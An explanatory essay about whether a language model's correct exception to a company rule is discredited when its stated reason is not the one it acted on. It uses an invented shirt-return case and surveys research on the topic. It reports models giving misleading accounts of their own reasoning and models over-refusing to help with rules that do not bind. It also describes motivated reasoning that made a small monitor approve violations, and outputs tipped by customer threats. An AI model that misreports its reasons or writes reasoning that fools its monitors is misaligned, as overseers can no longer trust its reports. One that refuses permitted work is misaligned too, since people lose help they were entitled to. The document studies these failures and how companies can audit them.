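# Does an unfaithful justification discredit a correct exception to a rule?

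## A right exception with a false reason

Many companies use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer customers and process requests, and give them rules to follow. No set of rules foresees every case, so a model sometimes makes a rule exception, meaning it decides not to apply a rule to a case that the rule's wording covers. Usually it also writes a reason. The exception can be right and the reason a good one, even if something else led the model to make the exception. Philosophers have long discussed people who give such reasons, courts have ruled on officials who do, and in the last few years researchers have run experiments on models.

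Suppose a model handles returns for a shirt company that takes shirts back only in their original condition. A customer writes that her shirt arrived torn, asks to return it, and adds that she will post a bad review if the company refuses. The model accepts the return and writes that the seller was at fault. Later, the company sends the model the same request without the threat, and it refuses. When the company restores the threat, the model accepts. The shirt, the policy and the request come from *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025), which found that most people would take the shirt back and most models would not. The threat and the later tests are invented for this example.

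Accepting the return still looks right. A rule about original condition presumably protects the company against customers who wear or spoil a shirt and then want their money back, and this customer did neither. The decision is substantively correct, meaning that the relevant facts and purposes support it, whatever led the model to it. The problem is the sentence about the seller's fault, which describes the shirt accurately but misstates the model's reason for accepting the return.

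### Justifying a decision and explaining it

A justification is an account of why a decision is right, while an explanation is an account of why someone made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009) illustrates the difference with Lancelot, who campaigns to save the rainforest only because he is in love with Guinevere, believes she cares about it, and hopes to impress her. These reasons explain his campaigning but do not justify it, because the campaign doesn't impress her and marrying her would make him miserable. But saving the rainforest is worthwhile, so if the campaign has some chance of working, there are excellent reasons for what Lancelot does, even though they are not his reasons for doing it.

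Like the shirt model, Lancelot acts well for a poor reason, but nothing in the story has him give a false account of himself. He could admit his reason. The model accepts the return for a poor reason and then writes down a better one. Acting for a poor reason and misreporting the reason can each occur alone. A model could accept the return to avoid a bad review and accurately write that it did. Or it could accept because the seller was at fault but write that it did so because the buyer is a valued customer.

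The newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes three kinds of reason. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is a consideration that the person takes to count in favour of the action, and in light of which she acts. An explanatory reason explains why she acted, whether or not she saw it as favouring the action. Shakespeare's Othello kills his wife Desdemona because he wrongly thinks she has betrayed him. He has no normative reason to kill her. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, and the explanatory reason is his belief in it, or his jealousy.

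Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, argues that motivating and explanatory reasons are distinct, though they can look the same. Fred's generosity explains why he gives a lot of money to charity, but it is not what he sees in favour of giving. She also argues that a reason belongs to a kind only through the part it plays in a given case, so a single fact can play several parts. For example, a nurse tells Jess to fast because Jess has an operation the next day. When a friend invites Jess to dinner, she mentions the same operation to explain why she is not eating.

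The model's sentence about the seller's fault can also be read in two ways: like the nurse's remark, as a reason for accepting the return, or like Jess's, as the reason the model accepted it. It is true on the first reading and false on the second. The wording doesn't show which is meant, and most readers will take it both ways.

In the shirt case, the tear on arrival is the normative reason. The bad review is the motivating reason, if a model can have motivating reasons at all. There might also be an earlier explanatory reason, such as training that rewarded the model whenever an angry customer calmed down. It is disputed whether a program takes anything to count in favour of anything, but the shirt case does not depend on the answer. We only need the operative reason, meaning the consideration that produced the decision, so that changing it would tend to change the decision. (The Stanford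 Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "the agent's operative reason" as another name for a motivating reason, but the sense here is causal and does not require a point of view.) The stated reason is the consideration that the model gives, either in its answer or in its chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer.

A decision can have more than one operative reason. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who vacuums early in the morning both because he will have no time later and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Perhaps the shirt model would also have refused a customer who made the same threat after tearing the shirt herself. If so, its decision depended on both the threat and the seller's fault, and the sentence about fault gives only one of the two reasons.

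### Faithful and plausible

Computer scientists drew a similar distinction while looking for ways to explain the outputs of systems too complicated to inspect directly. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. They had in mind separate tools for explaining language software, but Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, apply both terms to the accounts that models give of their own decisions. A stated reason can therefore be plausible without matching the operative reason.

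An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly decided its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they rely on the system more when it is right and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its outputs. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats utility, whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

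Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of any evaluation of faithfulness, because people who read an explanation assess its plausibility. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation she believes is the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst one she could get.

An unfaithful reason is harder to detect when the exception is correct. If a model decides wrongly, a careful reader may notice that the stated reason does not support the decision, though Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even then. When the decision is right and the stated reason is what makes it right, the argument has no flaw to notice. The shirt model's sentence would satisfy any reviewer because it is a sound justification. Only a test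 of what the decision depends on, such as sending the request again without the threat, could reveal that the stated reason was not the one the model acted on.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject a plain yes or no on whether an explanation is faithful. Because an explanation simplifies what it explains and so loses something, they expect the search for a strictly faithful one to fail. They would judge faithfulness by degree instead, a view that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts. Degrees suit the case in which threat and fault both had to be present, but help less where the stated reason made no difference.

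### Omission, substitution and motivated reasoning

Complaints that a model "did not give its real reason" run together three defects, and only two of them are failures of faithfulness.

A model may leave out the reason that decided the case. The company's log might accurately record that the shirt arrived torn, that the customer had a receipt and that the model approved the return, but not mention the review. How serious this omission is depends on what one expects of a written account. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that a model's computation runs in parallel across a large network, and that putting it into sentences means compressing it and choosing what to keep. An account that omits an influence may therefore be merely incomplete. That seems right for most influences, but Zaman and Srivastava extend the argument to influences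 that flipped the answer, where it is less persuasive, at least for someone who has to judge an exception. The log may describe real steps and still omit the factor that decided the outcome. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set a more workable standard, under which an account need not mention every computation but must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they guided the decision.

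A model may also replace its actual reason with a different one, as the shirt model does. This is worse for the reader than omitting the reason, because it gives her a false belief. Barez and colleagues make roughly this distinction when they call some accounts "lossy, not false" and others actively misleading. Their classification is debatable. Researchers who traced the workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, found that it added 36 and 59 partly with something like a lookup table, but when they asked how it had done so, it described carrying digits as children learn to do at school. Barez and colleagues count this as lossy, which seems generous, since the model described a definite method that excludes the shortcut it had used.

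A substituted reason is easiest to spot when the experimenter already knows the real one. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted the reason themselves. They asked three openly available models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, where Einstein appeared in over 99% of ordinary answers. Then they inserted a line into the model's chain of thought telling it to leave Einstein out, either because it hated humans or, more mildly, because pseudo-scientists had misused his name. Across fifty such questions, the expected name appeared in only 7% to 44% of answers, depending on the model and the reason. When asked why the name was missing, the three models gave the hateful reason in 1%, 5% and 18% of replies, and the milder one in 14%, 35% and 71%. Otherwise they typically gave a respectable but unrelated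 reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields.

Hao and colleagues counted a reply as an admission only if it both repeated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own, so the rates are low estimates. It is also strange to expect a model to own up to a planted thought. Still, the models gave the reason they acted on more often when it was presentable. A threatened review is not a presentable reason for a refund, so a model that grants the refund because of the threat may be less likely to say so.

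A false reason need not be a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a vain man who picks a shop because it has a mirror, though this never occurs to him. A model may be in a similar position. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that it has no access to the process that produced its output and writes its explanation the same way it writes everything else. Hao and colleagues lean the other way because they found internal activity associated with sycophancy and deception while models were making up their explanations, but that activity does not by itself show an intention to deceive.

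The remaining defect is motivated reasoning, which argues toward a conclusion the reasoner was already inclined to reach. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) takes the term from psychology and distinguishes it from unfaithfulness, since a chain of thought can faithfully record motivated reasoning. Suppose the shirt model writes, before it answers, that a bad review would hurt the company, that it would be better to accept the return, that "original condition" could mean condition on delivery, and that this reading allows the return. The text is faithful because it shows the model's motive. The reasoning is still flawed because the model looked only for arguments in favor of accepting, and it might have found some even if the customer had torn the shirt herself.

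The defects can also be in different texts. After that candid chain of thought, the same model could send the customer a reply that mentions only the seller's fault. The reply would then be unfaithful even though the chain of thought was faithful, so anyone judging "the stated reason" has to specify which text they mean. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a survey of deception in language models, lists one-sided emphasis, along with fabrication and omission, as a way a model's stated reasons can mislead. That description fits the reply better than the chain of thought, whose one-sidedness may accurately reflect how the model reached its decision.

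### Two claims, and what there is to discredit

Much of the disagreement over a case like this comes from two compatible claims. The first is that if the facts and the purpose of the rule support taking the shirt back, then taking it back was right, whatever the model's actual reason. The second is that trust in the model's later exceptions depends on whether the reason it gave was its actual reason.

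The claim about trust matters because of how the model will treat later customers. One might have received a torn shirt and ask politely for a refund, while another might have torn his own shirt on a fence and threaten a bad review. A model that responds to the seller's fault would refund the first and refuse the second. A model that responds to threats would do the reverse and be wrong both times. Yet on the original request, the two models would have made the same decision and could have given the same reason for it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, on average, models' stated reasons help other models predict what they will do. But about 7% of the explanations from leading models, and about 15% of those from two small ones, misled every predictor.

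Someone who accepts both claims can let the return stand and still stop the model from making further exceptions. Someone else can accept that the correct act is enough but deny that trust depends on the stated reason, arguing that a long run of correct exceptions is better evidence than anything a model writes about itself. A strict moralist may hold that an act done for a bad reason is not fully right, so a correct outcome is not enough, whatever one thinks about trust.

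The word "discredit" hides these differences because it does not specify what is discredited. If it is the act, the question is whether the company should undo the return. If it is the record, the problem is that an auditor could later take the sentence about the seller's fault in the company's files as evidence of how the model decides. If it is the model, the question is whether the company should keep letting it make exceptions without a person checking them. A customer who received a torn shirt has the same claim to her refund even if the company corrects its files and takes the model off returns the next day.

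## Judging the exception before reading the reason

The customer's claim to a refund depends on whether taking the shirt back was right, and reviewers can decide that without knowing what the model wrote. It is better if they decide before reading the model's sentence about the seller's fault, because that sentence reads like a finished answer to their question, and once they have read it they may only check whether it sounds right.

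Researchers already work this way when they need reliable answers to compare with a model's decisions. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), a study of models that approve or deny requests under written criteria, three people judged 40 of the requests. Each worked independently from a paraphrase of the policy and a sheet of facts, without seeing the answer the researchers expected. They could approve, deny or report insufficient information, and then agreed on a final answer.

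A company can copy most of this procedure. Its reviewers get the policy, the customer's request and the order record, but not the model's reply or chain of thought. Preferably, they don't see its decision until they have reached their own. Unlike the three annotators, who went by the written policy alone, they also have to consider what the policy is for, because otherwise they will call every exception a mistake.

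### From the facts to a verdict

The exception should be judged on the facts available to the model when it decided, including any it could have looked up. DiSorbo and colleagues' scenario stipulates that the shirt arrived torn. A real returns desk has the customer's word and perhaps a photo, a packing record and the date of her complaint.

Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, studied whether models help people get around rules that do not deserve obedience. The checks they wrote for their test cases are useful here. One tests whether a reader can assess the decisive facts. It rules out the case of a rancher who says that a permit takes thirty days and that he is losing a calf every night, because the case fails if either claim is false. Another tests whether the facts still support breaking the rule once the user's loaded language is removed. Suppose the customer calls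 the company a disgrace and threatens to leave a bad review, but also sends a photo from the day of delivery showing a torn sleeve with the tag still attached. The photo supports the exception. The threat belongs on the fact sheet because she made it, but it has no bearing on who tore the shirt.

Pattison and colleagues also reject cases in which nobody needs to break a rule. A therapist who wants to warn a client's ex-wife about a death threat is probably allowed to do so already. Likewise, if another clause in the company's terms covers damage in transit, the model that accepted the shirt applied that clause and made no exception.

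Once they have the facts, reviewers should write down the rule's purpose in a sentence, before they know which answer it will support. Policies often don't state their purpose. *PolicyBank* (2026), a paper on how AI agents come to understand the policies they work under, lists common gaps between a written policy and the behavior its writers intended, including unstated common-sense assumptions and overly restrictive wording. One of its test cases checks whether an agent will exchange a customer's defective helmet for an identical one or insist on a "different product option". Whoever wrote that phrase was probably thinking of customers who had changed their minds, just as whoever wrote "original condition" assumed that the shirt would be whole when it left the warehouse.

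A written purpose also shows which differences between cases matter. DiSorbo and colleagues varied the damage the shirt arrived with and found that people refused the return more often when it was ripped in half than when it was fraying, and more often when it was slightly torn than when it was torn. Only about fifty people saw each version, so chance may explain some of these differences. But if the rule exists to stop customers from damaging shirts and returning them, all four should get the same answer.

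Reviewers can still invent a purpose that suits the outcome they like, so it helps to ask whether the rule's author would accept the exception. The company's owner would very likely accept one for a customer who received a torn shirt and complained the same day. Pattison and colleagues call this kind of breach "against the letter but not the spirit". It can arise because the author never considered the situation, because the person breaking the rule knows something the author did not, or because the wording is ambiguous, as when a park bans vehicles and a child arrives in a motorized wheelchair. The torn shirt seems to fit the first of these best.

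But the author's answer might be no. The company might send damaged goods to a separate desk that bills the courier, and it would lose that money if the return were processed the ordinary way. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strict adherence may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people, and a reviewer looking at one request can easily miss such consequences. Following the wording doesn't guarantee the author's approval either. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 handled an airline booking through a loophole in the policy, which was technically valid but not what anyone had intended.

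Finally, reviewers should judge an exception by the evidence the model had when it made the decision. Suppose the courier's photo shows an intact shirt, the customer complains after six weeks, and the model accepts the return anyway. A month later the warehouse discovers that the whole batch had weak seams. The customer was telling the truth and should keep her refund, but the company should not count the decision as a good one, because the model went against all the evidence it had. Conversely, accepting the return based on the same-day photo was right even if the customer later admits that she cut the sleeve herself.

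This procedure does not include the model's motive, so it does not answer the strict moralist's objection. But it does let us determine whether the facts and the rule's purpose support the decision.

### When a rule fails to bind

An exception may be right even if the rule's author would reject it, because the rule itself may not deserve obedience. Pattison and colleagues draw on political philosophy to sort the reasons a rule may not be binding into four families, with 34 subtypes. The table gives one of their examples for each family, along with a version invented for the shirt company.

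| Why the rule fails to bind | Example from Pattison and colleagues | Shirt version |
|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate authority: whoever imposes the rule has no right to | A flight attendant orders a passenger to delete cabin photos that the airline allows | A warehouse contractor adds the "original condition" clause without the company's permission |
| Defective content: what the rule demands is wrong for everyone under it | A housing association charges all households equally for a pool that only the expensive section can use | The company deliberately makes customers pay for damage that it caused |
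| Unfair application: the rule is sound but operates unfairly | A street vendor gets a fine for having no permit while dozens of others on the block get none | The company refunds other torn shirts but holds this customer to the wording |
| Justified exception: the rule is valid and fairly applied, but the circumstances warrant breaking it | During a fire drill, a staff member takes a wheelchair user out through an emergency-only exit because the accessible route is blocked | The shirt arrived torn |

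A justified exception leaves the rule in force for everyone else. If the rule itself is defective, the company should stop applying it to anyone, and refunding one customer does not fix the problem.

The taxonomy needs some care when the model itself applies the rule, because Pattison and colleagues had in mind people who ask for help with rules that others impose on them. A returns model acts for the company that wrote the policy. It can reasonably conclude that the company never meant to exclude torn shirts, but if it concludes that the policy is unjust, it would usually do better to pass the case to a person than to overrule the company.

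### Recognizing a reason without acting on it

Pattison and colleagues used the taxonomy to build an experiment in which they settled whether each rule deserved obedience before any of the tested models replied. They had a model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, write 1,290 requests from users who want help breaking a rule, covering 19 kinds of authority from national governments to landlords. In the control requests, the rule was a good one. In the rest it was "defeated", meaning that it failed to bind for one of the four reasons. Automated filters discarded unsuitable cases, including any where a moderate, impartial person would not immediately agree about the rule. Two human reviewers then passed 98% of a sample of 200.

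They sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. GPT-5.4 then judged the replies without being told which model had written them. It recorded whether each reply gave help the user could act on, refused outright, or offered sympathy and alternatives that left the user unable to do what they had asked. It also recorded whether the reply engaged with the defeating reason, that is, whether it examined if the rule deserved compliance.

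The models declined to help with 75.4% of the requests to evade defeated rules, counting both outright refusals and deflections. They helped with the other 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the controls, so whether the rule was defeated made some difference. They still declined 59.6% of the requests that required no independently harmful knowledge, so dangerous requests do not explain the result.

Overall, 57.5% of the replies about defeated rules engaged with the defeating reason, as did 56.5% of those that declined to help. These figures imply a rate of about 61% among the replies that helped, so they were only slightly more likely than the refusals to discuss what was wrong with the rule. Grok-4 helped more often than any other model, including with a third of the controls. While many refusals engaged with the defeating reason, the published breakdown implies that about two-thirds of Grok-4's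 helpful replies never examined whether the rule deserved to be followed.

Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models' ability to reason about rules is "consistently overridden". They may be right, but a model can recognize that a rule is bad and have another reason to refuse. In one of their examples, a church youth counselor wants to delete a record showing that a boy is gay, because the church elders will tell the boy's violent father. Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledged the danger to the boy but would not help destroy the record, partly because the boy might need it if the abuse came to light. The judge found a separate harm like this in roughly 70% of the replies that declined to help, a rate the researchers think is too high.

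The experiment suggests that models can write a good account of why a rule should not apply and then either apply the rule or not. Finding such an account alongside an exception is therefore weak evidence that the account produced the exception. The experiment did not test what caused any particular decision, so it cannot show that the account had no effect either.

The automated judge adds some uncertainty. Two people checked 200 of its classifications. They agreed with it almost perfectly on whether a reply helped (Cohen's kappa was 0.891 and 0.933, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On whether a reply engaged with the defeating reason, kappa was only 0.591 and 0.514, because the judge marked replies as engaged when the people did not. When the judge found no engagement, the people agreed 96% of the time, so the true rate of engagement is probably below 57.5%. A reply also counted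 as engaged if it considered the objection but sided with the rule. The evidence that models usually decline is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they do so despite seeing what is wrong with the rule.

This judge also had an easier task than an automated reviewer of exceptions would have, since the researchers told it in advance why each rule should give way and a reviewer would have to decide whether it should. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked models to predict whether people would think it acceptable to break a moral rule in particular cases. According to DiSorbo and colleagues, those models performed close to chance and often gave the same answer to everything. Models have improved greatly since, but the 2024 and 2025 models that DiSorbo and colleagues tested mostly refused the torn shirt themselves. As reviewers, they might well have marked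 a correct exception as an error.

### What a persuasive reason does to a reviewer

Models can produce reasons for almost any conclusion. When a friend's spending limit for flour was $10 and the cheapest bag cost $10.01, GPT-4o refused to buy it. DiSorbo and colleagues asked it to reason from consequences, then from duty, then from virtue, and it justified the refusal each time. A reviewer who reads such an argument before judging the decision has to resist it while forming their own view.

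Howe and Carroll measured how well a model can do that. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, in five settings using reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. In one setting, the model received high scores for complying with harmful requests, such as one for instructions on robbing a bank. In the other four, it chose between two options and received high scores for preferring the risky one, the safe one, the immediate payoff or the delayed payoff. Each run had ten rounds. In every round, the model wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became examples of what to do and what to avoid.

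Howe and Carroll then gave each trained model a "constitution", a list of principles in its instructions that called for the opposite behavior. The model that had learned to comply with harmful requests was supposed to consider the user's intent and the possible harm, and the model that had learned to take the immediate payoff was supposed to prefer the delayed one. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then its answer.

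The more training the models had received, the less they followed the constitution, and the more they strained to justify their violations as compliance. One chain of thought argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry, raise awareness and so help to combat racism. Howe and Carroll had a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning in all the answers from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the two researchers also rated 50 examples by hand. These ratings matched the model's exactly on 27 examples and were within a point on 46. The average rating rose with training in all five settings.

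Part of this may come from Howe and Carroll's prompts. In the four settings with two options, the prompts told the model to say what it thought the right response was before it worked through the principles, which encourages it to defend its first answer. Howe and Carroll also tried telling the models to follow the constitution rigorously. The models then complied more often, but motivated reasoning usually still increased with training, though less smoothly.

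Howe and Carroll next tested a monitor, a model that checks another model's output. They used the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, without their additional training, and asked it whether each response followed the spirit of the constitution. It judged each response twice, once from the constitution and the final answer, and once with the reasoning included. Howe and Carroll counted the cases in which the monitor caught a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. That number grew during training in all five settings.

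The same could happen at the returns desk. Suppose the man who tore his own shirt on a fence gets a refund because of his threat. Anyone who sees the policy, the facts and the refund can tell that the refund was a mistake. But the model might have written that "original condition" is a vague phrase, that a well-made shirt should survive a fence, and that the policy exists to keep the trust of honest customers like this one. A tired reviewer who reads this might let the refund through.

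A better reviewer might not be fooled. When Howe and Carroll used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, the reasoning fooled it in only 0 to 2 of about 60 cases, however much training the other model had received. They reply that companies generally use small monitors because large ones are slow and expensive. They also argue that having the small monitor pass doubtful cases to a larger one would not solve the problem, because a monitor fooled by the reasoning would not flag the case as doubtful.

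Howe and Carroll also ran each experiment only once, with one small model. They trained it entirely on behavior that conflicted with its later instructions, which they doubt any leading developer would do. They counted only the violations that the reasoning hid, not any that reading it helped the monitor catch, so their experiments do not establish that reviewers are better off never seeing the reasoning.

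There is a good argument for reading the model's reason second, which takes little extra effort even for reviewers who are hard to fool. The reason may mention something they missed, such as a damage report from the courier. They should check whether the report exists and change their verdict if it does, but not just because the model argues well.

### When reviewers disagree

The torn shirt has been an easy case so far, though only 72.7% of the people DiSorbo and colleagues asked would have accepted the return. Suppose instead that the shirt arrived with a loose seam, which split the first time the customer wore it. The seller sent a defective shirt, but the customer wore it, so the rule's purpose gives reasons both for and against a refund. One careful reviewer might approve a full refund, another offer a replacement, and a third refuse.

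Borkakoty and colleagues built a test entirely out of cases like this. They wrote 40 return requests that depend on ambiguities in Amazon's return policy, such as what counts as "unused". They combined each request with ten simulated customers and had four models handle all 400 combinations. A case could end in one of seven ways, including a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement, a denial or a transfer to a human agent. All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of cases, and in 13.3% they reached four different ones. When the researchers repeated a sample of the cases, pairs of runs of the same model agreed between 28.6% and 69.5% of the time, depending on the model.

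These figures do not show how common hard cases are, because the researchers chose the requests for their ambiguity and used seven outcomes, so a partial refund and a full one count as disagreement. But the difficulty does not seem to come from the models alone, since two people who saw only the policies and ten of the requests also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were plausible. Borkakoty and colleagues therefore scored the models on whether the policy could justify their decisions, not on whether the decisions were right.

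Reviewers of exceptions should make a similar allowance, but they should first find out why they disagree. If they disagree about whether the seam was loose on arrival, they should look for the missing fact. If they agree about the seam and still reach different answers, more evidence won't help, and they can record only that the exception was defensible. Whoever wrote the policy may be able to settle the question for future cases. When Borkakoty and colleagues replaced each ambiguity with a definite rule, the models' scores for following the policy rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale.

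Until someone does that, other influences may decide such cases. In the same experiment, more neurotic or extraverted simulated customers got somewhat better results relative to the company's interests, and more agreeable ones did slightly worse. The effects were small, but the range of defensible outcomes was the same whatever the customer's personality. If a threat of a bad review tipped both decisions, the company can still say that accepting the torn shirt was right, but it can only say that accepting the return for the loose seam was defensible, and that the same model might have refused a politer customer.

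## Testing whether the stated reason was the operative one

Reviewers can agree that the company should take back the torn shirt without knowing whether the model accepted it because of the seller's fault or because of the threat. The model's own account can't settle which it was, so they have to work out what else would be true if the seller's fault had been the operative reason, and then check whether it is true. Some checks need only the company's log, while others need hundreds of new requests.

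### Does the decision follow from the reason?

The easiest check is to take the stated reason at face value and work out which decision it supports. If the model made a different decision, something besides that reason must have played a part.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, ran this check on models playing poker. Before each move, the model had to write down its equity (its estimated chance of winning) and its pot odds (the cost of staying in as a share of the pot after paying). It then restated a rule and announced its decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was higher by more than 0.05, and otherwise call (match the bet). In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its equity at 0.42 and its pot odds at 0.167, and restated the rule correctly. By its own numbers it should have raised, but it called, writing that the hand had only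 "marginal strength".

Wang could read 1,928 of Haiku's decisions in full, and 731 of them differed from the move that a separate calculation recommended. Of the 653 errors Wang could classify, 37.8% came from poor estimates of equity and 28.8% were close calls. In the other 33.4%, the decision did not follow from the model's own inputs and rule. Such decisions made up only 11.3% of all the readable ones. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, they made up 8.4% of errors and 3.1% of decisions.

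In all but one of Haiku's 218 breakdowns, the model chose a more cautious move than its rule required. A model that was bad at comparing two numbers would have erred in both directions, so general caution probably overrode the rule. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically, the breakdowns fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. A failed consistency check can therefore show that the stated reason did not fully explain the decision, and can also suggest what the operative reason was.

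The check can raise false alarms if a program has to extract the model's decision from free text. Wang also compared the decisions stated in the models' reasoning with the moves they made. A program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" found a mismatch in 26.4% of Haiku's moves and 22.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. But the reasoning often covered several moves before settling on one, and the program picked up the wrong one. When the models had to write their decision on a labeled line, the mismatches fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. A returns desk running this check should have the model record its decision in a fixed field.

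A more serious problem is that the shirt model passes this check, because its stated reason justifies accepting the return. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the reason is faithful.

The company can learn a little more from its log by checking the stated reason against other decisions. If the seller's fault was enough to justify this refund, other customers whose shirts arrived torn should have received refunds too. It would be suspicious if most of those who threatened a bad review got refunds and most of those who asked politely did not, but customers who threaten may also have worse tears or send more photos. To separate these possibilities, the company has to ask the model again.

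### Removing one consideration at a time

A counterfactual test changes one feature of a case and reruns it to see whether the model's decision depends on that feature. The company did this on a small scale by taking out the threat and putting it back. The result suggests that the decision depended on the threat, but a model that ignored the threat and accepted two-thirds of such requests at random would produce the same sequence of answers about 15% of the time.

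Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, give definitions that help in designing a larger test. They call an explanation sound if every factor it cites causally affected the answer, and complete if it cites every factor that did. They illustrate an incomplete explanation with an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the experimenters swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned the candidates' skills and ages, but never their gender.

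The sentence about the seller's fault may be both unsound and incomplete, so the company needs to test for each defect separately. The sentence was sound if the model stops accepting returns when the company removes the seller's fault from the case, and incomplete if the model stops accepting them when the company removes the threat.

Suppose that the company writes 200 variants of the original request, with different names, prices and wording, and sends each to the model in three versions. The baseline version keeps both the seller's fault and the threat. In another, the customer says that she tore the shirt herself but still threatens a bad review. In the last, the shirt arrived torn and she makes no threat. These are the invented results:

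| Version of the request | Returns accepted | Right decision | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived torn, with threat | 180 of 200 (90%) | Accept | 20 |
| Customer tore it, with threat | 172 of 200 (86%) | Refuse | 172 |
| Arrived torn, no threat | 62 of 200 (31%) | Accept | 138 |

Removing the seller's fault lowers the acceptance rate by 4 points. The standard error of that difference is √(0.90 × 0.10/200 + 0.86 × 0.14/200), or about 3.2 points, so the 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from -2 to 10 points. Removing the threat lowers the rate by 59 points, and the same calculation gives an interval from 51 to 67.

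The interval for the seller's fault includes zero, but that doesn't prove that the fault had no effect. With more requests, the company might find that the 4-point difference is real. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) could distinguish a difference of 3.8 points from chance because it used 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except for one claim, which the model would accept in one version and dispute in the other, and the researchers measured how often it summarized each version accurately. Still, any effect of the seller's fault is far smaller than the effect of the threat.

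I calculated the intervals as if the three groups of requests were separate samples, although the company built them from the same 200 texts. Counting the texts for which the decision changed, as Zahraei and colleagues did to test their pairs, would usually give a more precise result.

The audit also measures how reliable the model is. Only the seller's fault justifies the exception, so the 172 returns that the model accepted from customers who tore their own shirts were all mistakes. The test for an unsound reason therefore also detects wrong exceptions. In the version without the threat, the model made the opposite mistake and refused 138 customers who deserved a refund. These counts don't show how often the model errs in practice, which depends on how many customers tear their own shirts and how many make threats.

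This overlap exists only because the stated reason is the whole justification. If the company also accepted returns from loyal customers as a courtesy, some of the 172 refunds might be right for that reason, and the reviewers would have to judge them individually.

### Finding out what to remove

The company suspected the threat because it was the most obvious irrelevant part of the request. Other cases may have no obvious suspect. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that looks for possible causes. It collects 30 responses to each of many prompts, and a model called the investigator picks out surprising behavior, proposes causes and runs 5 to 15 experiments to test them.

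In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function that picks a random number. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but they were not the maximum and minimum in the arithmetic, and Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator changed only the names, to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

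Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as mattering if it changed the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points and as not mattering if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. They excluded edits in between. By that standard, the threat in the shirt audit matters and the seller's fault does not. An investigation by a leading model costs about one or two dollars, so cost is a weak reason to skip the test when the decision involves more than the price of a shirt.

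The company could also ask the model what would have changed its decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often propose edits that do change their decisions. But one prompting method, which guided them with rationales, produced edits that looked more like those a person would choose and were less faithful. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict which edits would change their own behavior. They found no evidence that the models had special access to their own workings, because a different model trained on the same data did just as well. They also gave an outside model three tools for reading a model's internal activity, and none improved its predictions. A model's answer is therefore useful for choosing which version of the request to test next, but the company still has to run the test.

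Luo and colleagues use the same idea to change the decision itself. Their method removes everything in the request that the model's explanation does not credit, then resubmits the request in a fresh conversation. The new answer replaces the old one. On 100 questions from a benchmark for social bias, this halved the number of hidden influences on Qwen3.5-27B, from 12 to 6. The method does not correct unsound reasons, and that model's explanations had 25 of those before the researchers intervened.

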